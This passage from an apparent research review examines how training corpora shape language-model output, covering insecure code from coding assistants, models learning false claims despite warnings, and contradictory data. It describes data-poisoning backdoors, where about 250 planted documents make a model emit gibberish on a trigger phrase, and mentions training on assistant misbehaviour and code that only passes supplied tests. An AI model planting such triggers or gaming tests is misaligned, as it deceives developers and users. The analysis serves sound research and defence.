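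Lack of knowledge is a less likely cause, at least for GPT-4. When the researchers told it exactly what to do (refuse requests that contain an upward step and change nothing else), it usually produced a working patch by the second attempt. When they just asked chatbots to fix the path traversal, the results were erratic and sometimes introduced new flaws. This difference fits McCoy and colleagues' argument that models tend to produce the more common output when the prompt allows several, but it fits the shortest-program explanation equally well.

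To separate the two, researchers could train two small models on the same corpus, except that in one version every vulnerable server includes the repair. The 1,600 tested patches would supply most of the replacement files. If both models wrote the flaw equally often, the copies would not be the cause. A third corpus could keep one server from each group of near-duplicates, to test whether the number of copies matters or only the presence of the pattern. Repairing just the tutorials, or just the projects, would show which has more influence.

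An easier test would use a model with a public training corpus, as Liu and colleagues did for facts. One could count the safe and unsafe versions of many code patterns in the corpus and compare these counts with what the model writes. A correlation would not show that frequency drives the model's answers, because short programs are common partly because they are short, and the model may favor short code regardless of how common it is. To separate the two explanations, one could look for a programming language in which the popular file-server example includes the check. The model should tend to include the check in that language if it follows frequency, but omit it if it favors brevity.

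### Insecure code in other studies

Researchers have measured how often coding assistants suggest insecure code since the first widely used assistants appeared. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, which first appeared in 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave 89 programming scenarios to GitHub Copilot, then based on OpenAI's Codex model, and found vulnerabilities in 40 per cent of its suggestions (recounted in Blain and Noiseux, *Broken by Default*, 2026).

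GitHub responded to the problem by filtering Copilot's suggestions. By 2023, the filter screened for the most common insecure patterns in Python and JavaScript, including path injections, the type of flaw in this snippet (GitHub, *CodeQL team uses AI to power vulnerability detection in code*, 2023). The Copilot in the file-server test was a separate product, Microsoft's chat assistant. A filter changes what the user sees but not what the model has learned, so a product can produce insecure code less often than its model does. A low rate of insecure code from the product therefore does not prove that the corpus was clean.

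Asking for secure code was not enough in later tests either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Popular LLMs Found to Produce Vulnerable Code by Default* reports that Backslash Security, which sells security products, tested seven versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Even prompts with general or specific security requirements often led to code with common flaws, including path traversal.

Blain and Noiseux ran a much larger test, giving 500 programming tasks to seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found at least one flaw in 55.8 per cent of the 3,500 programs, with rates for individual models ranging from 48.4 to 62.4 per cent. The flaw rate was 56 per cent for tasks that involved outside input, such as file paths and database queries, 87 per cent for integer arithmetic and 25 per cent for cryptography.

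They then repeated 50 of the tasks with five models, adding an instruction to follow good security practice. The average flaw rate fell only from 64.8 to 60.8 per cent. Mistral Large improved by 12 points, while Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse. Results on memory-allocation tasks hardly changed. Blain and Noiseux suspect the training corpus is the reason, since most C code on the internet omits the relevant check. They did not count such code, so their explanation is the same kind of inference as in the file-server case and is open to the same objection, that code without a check is also shorter.

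Blain and Noiseux's flaw rates need some caution because they founded the company whose tool detected the flaws. Six other tools together flagged only 7.6 per cent of a set in which theirs flagged 64.8 per cent. They argue that the other tools cannot do the arithmetic needed to find an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. For 1,055 findings, their tool computed a specific input that would trigger the fault, which is strong evidence that the fault exists, but whether an attacker could supply that input depends on the rest of the program. They also tried to exploit seven flaws and succeeded with six. A recent version of Python blocked the seventh, a path traversal, by itself, which suggests that a safer programming environment can make a bad habit harmless without any change to the corpus.

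Another of their results bears on how a model can produce a flaw that it can also identify. They returned 89 programs with proven flaws to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models labelled 70 of them (78.7 per cent) vulnerable. This resembles the advantage of the follow-up request in the file-server test. However, every program was flawed, so a model that labelled all code vulnerable would have scored 100 per cent. A fair measure would also include sound programs.

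Models trained on much the same public code can be expected to make the same mistakes. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for three office scripts each, one to collect data from web pages, one to send emails and one to sort files. The nine scripts contained 17 kinds of flaw. Nine of these kinds appeared in scripts from all three chatbots, and only three appeared in scripts from just one. Path traversal occurred in all three types of script.

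The overlap is suggestive, but the sample is small and the method has a weakness. The coding agent Claude Code was told to list at most five problems in each of the nine scripts, and it listed five every time. The limit therefore determined the total of 45, and part of the overlap may come from the reviewer's habit of looking for certain flaws. The chatbots may also have made the same mistakes for reasons other than a shared corpus, since they all received the same instructions, which did not ask for security.

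Adding "make it secure" to a prompt has mixed results, so some developers instead use retrieval to give the model vetted code, which is a form of source weighting.

### Whether newer models still do it

Most of the models in these studies were not the strongest available at the time. Blain and Noiseux chose their models partly for cost and left the most capable versions for later work.

The security website AppSec Santa (2026) tested stronger models. In JavaScript, the language of the snippet, it found flaws in 22.2 per cent of programs by Grok 4, 26.7 per cent by Claude Opus 4.6 and 31.1 per cent by DeepSeek V3. These rates are well below those of Blain and Noiseux, but the tasks and detection methods differ, so the comparison cannot establish a trend. Path traversal was still among the ten most common weaknesses, with 10 or 12 of the 175 confirmed findings (the site gives both figures).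 The most common weakness, with 32 findings, was also a missing check, which let programs fetch any web address a user supplied.

Newer models also have trouble with repairs. CyberScoop reports research in which patches by ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were more likely to fail, or to introduce new flaws, than to fix a vulnerability completely. Repairing existing code differs from writing a new server and is often harder, so these results are weak evidence of what the same models would write by default. They are, however, a reason not to rely on a follow-up request to remove the flaw.

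At least some models of early 2026 thus still wrote code with path traversal vulnerabilities, possibly at a lower rate. None of these later tests repeated the file-server prompts, so it is unknown whether the 2010 pattern itself has weakened. The exact prompts are in the supplementary material to Akhoundali and colleagues' paper, and repeating the test would take only 20 conversations per model.

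## False claims learned from documents that deny them

People copied the file-server code without the warnings that others had posted under it. A company could keep warnings from being lost this way by putting one in every document. But experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that even if all 60 workaround reports in the invoicing archive ended with "do not do this again", a model trained on them would mostly learn the workaround rather than learn that engineers should leave certificate verification on.

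### Training on claims marked as false

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these experiments in *Negation Neglect*. They made up six claims, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. For each claim, they had a language model write about 10,000 synthetic documents that treat the claim as settled and add detail. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, mentions discussion threads about whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility.

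Mayne and colleagues then made a second version of each document, adding several sentences at the beginning and end that said the content was false and that nobody should believe it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model, separately for each claim and each version. They then asked each fine-tuned model 50 questions about its claim, some designed to show whether it was only repeating the documents. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

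Before fine-tuning, the average belief rate was 2.5 per cent. It rose to 92.4 per cent after training on the plain documents and to 88.6 per cent after training on the documents with warnings. The effect also appeared in Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model.

The researchers then tried stronger forms of denial.

| What the documents contained | Belief rate after training |
|---|---|
| The claim, no warning | 92.4% |
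| The claim, with warnings at the beginning and end | 88.6% |
| The same, plus warnings around every sentence that states the claim | About the same |
| The claim, with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Only denials, such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold" | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

Stating the correct fact, in this case that Noah Lyles won the race, cut the belief rate by more than half. It helped least with the more plausible claims.

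The 7 per cent in the last row is for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, is a dentist. After training on many statements that he was not a dentist, the model still tended to write "dentist" when filling a gap in a sentence, although its answers to open questions denied that he was one. The figure fell to 1.6 per cent when the researchers excluded words related to dentistry from the loss, so the denials had evidently linked his name to the profession.

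The last row differs from the others in more than the position of the word "not", because Mayne and colleagues wrote new documents for it that discuss the claim as a myth. The documents with warnings still contain pages of supporting detail, which may explain part of the difference in results.

Weaker labels did no better than outright warnings. When the researchers marked the claims as fictional, or as having a 3 per cent probability of being true, the smaller Qwen model's belief rate rose from 12 to more than 97 per cent in every version. *AI si zapamatovala nesmysl lépe než upozornění, že jde o lež*, a Czech news article about the study on cdr.cz, reports that labelling the source as unreliable also failed.

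Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had already seen a milder form of the effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They put a disclaimer at the top of every document, in one version listing exactly which parts were false. The disclaimers reduced belief in egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but made little or no difference to plausible ones, which would include a claim like "Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane". The TLS workaround is more plausible still, because the service does come back.

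### Why reading and training differ

The same models usually applied the warnings when Mayne and colleagues put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, and the belief rate was only 15.3 per cent. A model can use a warning in its prompt when it answers. Training has no comparable step at which the model can use the warning to filter what it learns.

In a document with a warning, the claim comes after the warning, so the loss is lowest when P(claim | warning) is high. The loss does not directly measure P(claim | question), where a user asks about the race without a warning. A model can fit the documents by predicting the claim only after a warning, which would be harmless, or by making the claim more probable everywhere.

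Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model could fit the documents with warnings without accepting their claim, in this case that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model on these documents and on 150 questions whose answers did not accept the claim. The model learned to reject the claim in conversation, and its average loss on unseen documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12. Without the 150 questions, the loss also reached 1.12, but the model accepted the claim. A difference in loss therefore cannot explain why the model learned the false belief.

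When the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the belief rate quickly rose again. They conclude that models have a bias towards representing what they train on as true, and that a solution in which the model denies the claim is unstable. They don't know what causes the bias. Penman suggests that the warnings may contain too few tokens relative to the rest of the document. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since warnings around every sentence did not help either.

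Writing the denial into the statement itself avoids the problem. The documents then never contain the claim's wording, so "did not win" becomes the more probable continuation both in the documents and in a model's answer.

Penman's own remedy changes the training rather than the documents. He built a small additional network that edits each update to the model's parameters during training. To train this network, he used answers from a copy of the model that had been told which material was fictional. Without the network, Qwen3-8B called the claims fictional only about 9 per cent of the time, even after training on documents that labelled them as fictional. With the network, and with no labels in the documents, it did so between 76 and 94 per cent of the time in four tests. The method has been shown only on this fairly small model, and preparing the network took about 190 hours of processor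 time on high-end chips.

### From claims to behaviour

The results about Olympic medals concern false claims, so they might not apply to a workaround, which is something people do. To test behavior, Mayne and colleagues also generated conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each introduced by a warning that the model should not respond like this. Qwen3-30B-A3B misbehaved about as often after training on these conversations as after training on the same conversations without warnings. The effect was strongest for questions similar to those in the conversations, and some other models did not show it.

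An experiment on insecure code comes closest to the invoicing case. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on several kinds of text about vulnerabilities, each mixed with clean code, then asked the model for programs that could plausibly contain these flaws, including database queries and file operations.

| Text added in fine-tuning | Programs with the flaw |
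|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Insecure code, presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code, marked "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

All these percentages are multiples of 1/30, which suggests that each row covers 30 programs. The warnings would then account for a difference of two programs, 23 compared with 25. A test this small could easily miss a moderate benefit, but it does show that the warnings did not prevent most of the harm. The rise from five programs to ten after training on descriptions alone could be chance.

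The model trained on warnings included the warning in every program it wrote. About a quarter of these programs did not have the flaw but were still labeled "DO NOT USE", because the model had learned the label as part of the format. The label might still make an engineer stop and think, unlike the false answers about Ed Sheeran.

Enkhbayar reports that asking the fine-tuned model for secure code had no effect, while telling it that its training might be compromised eliminated the flaw. These results are hard to interpret because one of the prompt tests has a starting rate of 7 per cent, far below 76.7 per cent.

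### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Instructing a model to misbehave during training can work better than warning it not to. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) changes the training prompts so that they request the unwanted behaviour. For example, if the sample answers contain code that passes only the supplied test, the prompt asks for such code. The developers leave the request out when people use the model, and the model then misbehaves less than it would after ordinary training on the same answers.

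Slocum and colleagues found a similar result for factual claims. They trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction saying that certain claims were false and that the model must pretend they were true. Without the instruction, the model no longer accepted the claims. This approach worked less well in ordinary documents than in conversations.

The likely reason is that the request already makes the bad answer probable, so training changes the model little, and the changes it does make are tied to the request. A warning instead makes the bad answer that follows less probable. In a short experiment outside their paper, Mayne and colleagues placed a paragraph describing the false claim before each document and excluded that paragraph from the loss. This prevented any increase in belief, even though the model still trained on the whole document.

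A company that fine-tunes on pairs of incidents and mitigations could try this by adding "restore service as fast as possible, even if it is insecure" to the input of each workaround report. Nobody seems to have tested it on such data. The behaviour may also return. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, found that prompts could still bring out suppressed traits fairly easily, and that even "You write secure code" could do so in models trained on insecure code.

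### How far the results apply

Fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one claim is very different from pretraining, where a false claim is a tiny part of a huge and varied corpus. One objection to Mayne and colleagues is that if models generally ignored labels marking content as false, they would treat Harry Potter as real. A co-author replied that many documents plainly describe Harry Potter as a character in books and films, so the model does not depend on a label attached to the story. This is a fair answer, but it implies that labels matter less in pretraining than the supply of other documents on the subject. The team also tried, on a small scale, to teach a model what such labels mean by training it on many labelled examples, with mixed or negative results.

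Models can also learn a false claim from posts that make up a small share of their training text. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The posts made up 1.76 per cent of the training tokens. When asked for summaries and briefings on the fires, models trained on the posts claimed arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after training on corrected versions of the posts and one after training on neutral text. Tian and Rizoiu did not test posts with warnings attached.

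Retracted scientific articles are a natural example of text with a warning at the top. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. Each model classified more than 80 per cent as not retracted. This result fits the experiments but does not confirm them, because a model may have trained on copies from before the retraction, which carried no notice.

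The size of the archive matters too. Slocum and colleagues usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents before a model accepted a false fact, far more than the 60 workaround reports. However, their facts were new to the model or contradicted what it already knew, whereas advice to switch off verification is already common online. For plausible facts, they also got the same belief rate by training repeatedly on a smaller, much less varied set of documents.

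It is less clear how often a learned claim affects what a model does. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on simple statements of false capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8 per cent of direct tests. But when a game used their yes-or-no answers to pick a city, it picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Slocum and colleagues found that models did use false facts in practical tasks such as writing code. They had trained on much more varied documents. When they used paraphrases of one text instead, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions but applied it less elsewhere. If the same is true of incident reports, the 20 independent workaround reports could influence an assistant's actions more than the 40 copies of the template.

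Some informal follow-ups suggest that the wording of a label matters. In one, a plain statement that the document was false had little effect, but attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding a denial by a credible expert, reduced belief considerably. But the experimenter tested only one claim, and later agreed that the improvement came largely from differences in phrasing, such as whether the label mentioned athletics or medals. One *Negation Neglect* author also recalled that a model trained on an invented San Francisco earthquake sometimes dismissed it as the plot of a disaster film. A label may help more if it connects the claim to a fiction the model already knows, but this is a guess.

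### Wording an incident report

Suppose an engineer in the invoicing example wrote "Switched off certificate verification. Service restored." A colleague who later installed the missing certificate could amend the line by attaching a warning:

> Switched off certificate verification. Service restored. Warning: this is insecure and must not be repeated.

Or the colleague could build the denial into the sentence:

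> Switching off certificate verification does not repair this fault; installing the company's own certificate does.

Based on these results, a model fine-tuned on the first version would suggest the workaround almost as often as one trained on the original line, though it might add the warning, as Enkhbayar's model did. The second version should do much better, because it never presents the workaround as the solution and it names the right one. It could still fail as the dentist claim did, because a model completing a line of configuration, where it can't write "does not", may produce the setting that the reports repeatedly mention.

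A document can truthfully deny that Sheeran won the Olympic race, but the engineer did switch verification off, and the report has to record that for anyone who needs to switch it back on. It can therefore deny only that this was a repair. The company could keep the full history for its staff and give the model a version that mentions only the certificate. Enkhbayar's model had its lowest rate of flaws after training on secure code alone, but the difference from the untrained model, three flawed programs compared with five, is too small to mean much.

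In a RAG system, the attached warning is more likely to work because the model reads it in the prompt. But many of these systems split documents into passages before searching them, which can separate the warning from the workaround. The second version keeps both in one sentence.

Rewriting a few reports would not be enough in either system, because the rest would still present the workaround as the solution. One automatic replacement could correct nearly all 40 copies of the template, but someone would have to read and rewrite the other 20 reports individually.

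## What models learn from a corpus that contradicts itself

If the company corrects some of its incident reports and leaves the rest, its archive will contain recommendations for both the workaround and the repair. The frequency-matching result predicts that a model trained on it will divide its probability between the two according to how often each occurs. Researchers have tested this prediction by writing the training text themselves, so they know exactly how often each answer appears. Frequency explains much of what they found. But at equal frequency, wrong answers that followed a shared pattern competed more strongly with the correct answer than wrong answers that differed at random.

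### Scattered errors and consistent errors

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared in the corpus twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a solution containing an error. For example, a correct solution simplifies 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 15, while a corrupted one might arrive at 2x + 11.

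In one version of the corpus, the errors are random and differ from problem to problem. In another, every error of a given type comes from a single false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Krestnikov trained models of four sizes, from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, four times each.

To see which solution a model favoured, he listed every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced for a problem and calculated

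share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over all the wrong solutions).

A model that reproduced the frequencies in the corpus would score exactly 0.5, because half the solutions to each problem are correct.

| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
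| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the false rule was consistent, no model favoured the correct solution. The scores were a little below 50 per cent largely because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and models tend to assign shorter texts a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the scores ranged from 46.7 to 49.3 per cent.

With random errors, the largest model favoured the correct solution, and the figure was almost the same with a separately generated corpus, at 59.4 per cent. The smaller models' low scores do not show that they favoured errors, because small models spread some of their probability over wrong solutions that never occur in the corpus. On a related corpus with no errors, the 3.5-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a probability of only 64 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent for the largest model.

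One possible explanation is that correct solutions to different problems follow the same rules, so learning one helps a model predict the others, whereas it must memorise each random error separately. Krestnikov started from a stronger idea, reflected in the paper's title, that models favour whichever set of answers they can compress the most. He tested this by making a false rule longer and more complicated, but the share of correct answers did not rise. He now describes compression as the motivation for his experiments and has no measurements showing that it is the cause.

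The evidence for predictability is stronger. Krestnikov varied the method of choosing wrong answers for the corpus, then scored models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on new problems.

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Correct share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By one false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| By adding an amount that depends on one digit in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |

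In the last row, a model can learn to work out the wrong answer from the digit. Krestnikov points out that a share below 50 per cent does not prove that the model favours that answer, because it may only be less sure of the correct one. When he compared the correct answer with only the wrong answer that the rule would select, a 474-million-parameter model still gave the correct one about 65 per cent of the probability.

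For one false rule, models of all four original sizes gave the correct solution more than half the probability, even though the error was consistent. The rule changed only the first multiplication and left the remaining steps correct. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

He also varied the ratio of wrong to correct solutions. When solutions that followed a false rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the smallest model gave the wrong solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72 per cent of comparisons. At 80 to 20 it did so in 90 per cent. Random errors misled the models much less. With four different errors for each correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one 36 per cent of the probability, although correct solutions made up only 20 per cent of the total.

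The TLS workaround resembles a consistent false rule more than a random error, because it uses the same configuration line on every machine. The repair varies more, since the right certificate file and its location depend on the software. If Krestnikov's results carry over to incident reports, training would do little to filter out the workaround, and the repair might even be harder to predict than the workaround.

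It is uncertain whether these findings carry over. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about models in production. In one test on ordinary text, he consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that "France" always became "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text did not favour the originals.

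### How the number of wrong answers distorts the measurement

Researchers often measure a preference for truth by comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one, which can make a model look more truthful than it is. Suppose half the answers in a corpus are correct and all have the same form, while the other half are divided equally among four errors. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.125. The correct answer then wins every comparison by four to one, even though the model would be wrong half the time if it sampled from these probabilities.

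The first version of Krestnikov's paper had this problem. He trained models on corpora with different numbers of false rules, choosing one at random for each problem. The correct answer won 47 per cent of comparisons with one false rule and 79 per cent with two, and he presented this increase as his main evidence about the cause. He withdrew the claim after adding up the probabilities of all the wrong answers, which made the correct share 47.9 per cent with one rule and 47.8 per cent with two. His figure of 59.0 per cent for random errors would have been 77.6 per cent if he had counted only the wrong solution that occurred in the corpus.

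The split between errors affects what the model writes, even though it isn't evidence that the model prefers truth. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable answer, so it will choose a correct answer with a probability of 0.5 over four errors at 0.125 each. A model can therefore be more accurate than the people who wrote its corpus. *Transcendence* (2024) proves this for a person who answers at random with probability ρ and correctly the rest of the time. If there are ten possible answers and ρ is 0.8, the person gives each wrong answer 8 per cent of the time and the correct one 28 per cent. A model that learned these frequencies exactly would always be right at temperature zero, even though the person is wrong 72 per cent of the time.

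This works only if the errors are uncorrelated, as *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states. If the person gave the same wrong answer each time, that answer would have 72 per cent of the probability and the model would always repeat it. Krestnikov's results with 86-million-parameter models are consistent with this. At temperature zero, models trained on random errors solved 52.8 per cent of test problems, and those trained on a false rule solved 35.5 per cent.

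### One workaround and five wordings of the repair

The same arithmetic can favour bad advice. Suppose half of all reports of a fault recommend the repair, but engineers word it in five ways, each found in 10 per cent of reports. Another 30 per cent recommend the workaround in one identical line. The remaining 20 per cent describe 20 other steps, each found in 1 per cent. If a model matches these frequencies and chooses each recommendation as a whole, the temperature setting determines whether the repair or the workaround is more common in its answers.

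| Temperature | Repair, any wording | Workaround | Other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 63% | 1% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 1, the model recommends the repair more often than the workaround, as the reports do. At temperature 0, it always recommends the workaround, because the workaround's 30 per cent share is larger than that of any single wording of the repair.

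The calculation assumes that the wordings diverge early. A language model generates one token at a time, so the result depends on how the sentences begin. If the repairs start with "Install", "Add", "Copy", "Import" and "Restore", each of those words has a probability of 10 per cent, and "Switch", which begins the workaround, is the most likely first word at 30 per cent. If four of the five repairs start with "Install", that word has 40 per cent and the model goes on to describe the repair. A program that compared whole sentences would choose the workaround in either case.

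Splitting does the most damage when an assistant writes its recommendation freely, as the incident assistants in Ahmed and colleagues' study did. If an engineer instead asks whether to switch verification off and the model has to answer yes or no, all five repairs count towards the same answer.

Varied wording also helps models use a fact, an advantage the calculation leaves out. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on one repeated sentence with training on restatements, questions and answers, and implications of the same fact. Models trained on the repeated sentence were less accurate on questions that required them to apply the fact or combine it with others. Training on 24 varied prompts for recall and paraphrase helped, even without examples of the fact in use.

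More repetition may not make up for a lack of variety. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model trained on facts only as plain statements completed those statements with over 99 per cent accuracy but failed when asked for the same facts as a list. Longer training did not fix this. A model that had earlier learned to answer several forms of request did much better, which suggests that a general-purpose assistant would have less trouble.

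A model may therefore learn more usable knowledge from five wordings of the repair than from one workaround line, yet be less likely to give the repair when asked the usual question. This is a particular problem for incident assistants, because an engineer's prompt looks much like the beginning of an old report.

### Style and agreement with other documents

When two conflicting answers occur equally often in a corpus, a model may instead rely on features of the documents that contain them. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn to recognise a "truthful persona", a group of sources that tend to be accurate and share features such as a formal style.

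Joshi and colleagues tested this with arithmetic equations, each labelled with one of four invented authors. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. In one corpus, two authors used the true meaning at least 80 per cent of the time for all operators, and the other two used it at most 20 per cent of the time. In the other corpus, each author was reliable on different operators, so there was no group of generally truthful authors. They then tried to predict from a model's internal values whether its next answer would be true. Their predictions were much better for models trained on the first corpus. Accurate statements are apparently not enough for a model to learn to distinguish true from false if nothing marks their authors as a group.

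Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested the effect of particular writing styles. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two sets of biographies that conflicted on every detail, from birth date to employer. One set might read like newspaper articles and the other like novels, with openings such as "Once upon a time". Each version of a person's life appeared in five texts, so both were equally frequent. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on both sets and counted how often the model gave the first set's version a higher probability.

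| Comparison | First version more probable |
|---|---|
| Newspapers and novels | 63.9% |
| Scientific reports and novels | 61.8% |
| Newspapers and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspapers and scientific reports | 50.3% |

The model also learned faster from newspaper-style and scientific texts when it trained on one style at a time. It preferred newspapers to novels just as strongly when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so it was not simply matching their style. These effects are modest, since 50 per cent would mean no preference, and they vary with the kind of fact. The model preferred newspapers to novels in 80 per cent of comparisons about birth dates but only 55 per cent of those about employers. In the Pythia family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

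Li and colleagues suspected that models favour formal text because it usually agrees with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, whose biographies of the same people always contradicted each other. For some people, they added unattributed biographies, which agreed with group A nine times as often as with group B. For the rest, the corpus contained only one biography from each group. After training, the model tended to favour group A's version even for the people without added biographies. When the added biographies supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference.

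The added texts could also change a preference the model already had. Its preference for newspapers disappeared when the texts supported newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when they supported novels nine to one. Repetition can therefore benefit a source even on questions where no other document repeats its claims, as long as other documents repeat its claims on other questions.

This might help or harm the invoicing company. Its two security standards are formal and carefully written, which should lead a model to favour them. But most of the archive agrees with the workaround reports, so a model could learn that the incident template is the more dependable source. Both outcomes are speculative, because Li and colleagues tested only invented biographies and did not control pretraining.

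In a later paper, *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two biographies that differed in one fact, such as the person's university. They also trained a second version of each model on only one biography per person. In GPT-2 XL, both versions' confidence in their answer rose steadily through the middle layers. In the last few layers, confidence fell in the version trained on conflicting biographies but not in the other.

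Pham and colleagues then copied the internal values of one layer from the conflict-free version into the other. Depending on the model, this switched the answer from one biography's fact to the other's in 21 to 67 per cent of cases. With conflicts about real subjects, the range was 14 to 43 per cent. In many cases, the model had evidently retained the fact it didn't give as its answer. Adding corrected reports to an archive may likewise make a model more likely to suggest the repair without removing the workaround from what it has learned.

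Source preferences also appear when the conflicting statements are in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that models favour information from institutions over that from individuals and social media. However, no model in *The SMeL Test* (2025) consistently trusted the correct source when sources disagreed.

Results for a single model also need caution, because its behaviour can change sharply during pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked successive checkpoints of OLMo3-32B to solve sums after showing them examples whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3. A model that continued the sequence instead of doing the sum would answer 4. Accuracy was 81 per cent at 2.17 trillion training tokens, zero at 2.19 trillion and almost 82 per cent at 2.21 trillion. They saw similar swings when they tested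 whether models could tell surprising truths from common misconceptions, even though scores on standard tests remained stable. An experiment on conflicting text might therefore give a different result if it started from the next checkpoint.

### Number of documents and share of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where adding good text to a corpus does not dilute the bad, although it should if frequency matching decides what a model writes. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora that contained a small number of planted documents, each made up of some ordinary text, a rare phrase and then gibberish. They wanted to find out how many such documents would make a model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its prompt.

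About 250 documents were enough to plant the behaviour at every model size, while 100 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. In further tests with another planted behaviour, and in fine-tuning, the number of documents again mattered much more than their share of the training data.

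This is compatible with frequency matching, because the model would match frequencies among the texts that follow a particular prompt. The rare phrase occurs only in the planted documents, so gibberish follows it 100 per cent of the time however large the corpus is. A contested question is different, because other documents answer it too and their number usually grows with the corpus. The figures in this table are invented, except for the 250.

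| Prompt | Size of corpus | Documents with the bad answer | Documents with another answer | Frequency-matching probability of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare phrase | Small | 250 | 0 | 100% |
| Rare phrase | 20 times larger | 250 | 0 | 100% |
| Contested question | Small | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Contested question | 20 times larger | 250 | 5,000 | 4.8% |

The last row assumes that nobody repeats the bad answer as the corpus grows. If people keep copying it as fast as others write good answers, its probability stays at 50 per cent.

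The failure with 100 documents shows that a share of 100 per cent is not enough either. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model must train on a pattern for a certain number of steps to learn it. They also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the greater amount of ordinary text in their training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the planted behaviours, so the effect is not necessarily permanent.

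For ordinary facts, the number of documents is a less reliable guide to whether a model will learn them. In *Rewriting History* (2025), adding documents about a fact during pretraining generally helped a model learn it and removing them hindered it, but models failed to learn some facts despite the additions and learned others despite the removals. Slocum and colleagues usually needed thousands of documents for each false fact, far more than 250.

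Technical advice can resemble the rare phrase more than the contested question. Many people have written about whether to verify certificates, but an error message from one version of one product may appear only in a single forum thread and its copies. If the thread recommends a workaround, no amount of text on other subjects will reduce the workaround's share of the answers to that message. A page with the proper fix would reduce it, but one such page against 250 copies would make up only 0.4 per cent of the answers.

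## Repeated passages that override more credible sources

A model could still follow one page with the proper fix over 250 copies of a bad answer if it gave that page's author more weight. A RAG system can put the source's name next to each passage, so a model could in principle follow a security team's standard over a dozen copied reports. Schuster and colleagues tested such conflicts and found that models favoured the more credible source, but that the preference reversed when the less credible claim appeared twice.

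### Conflicting facts from invented sources

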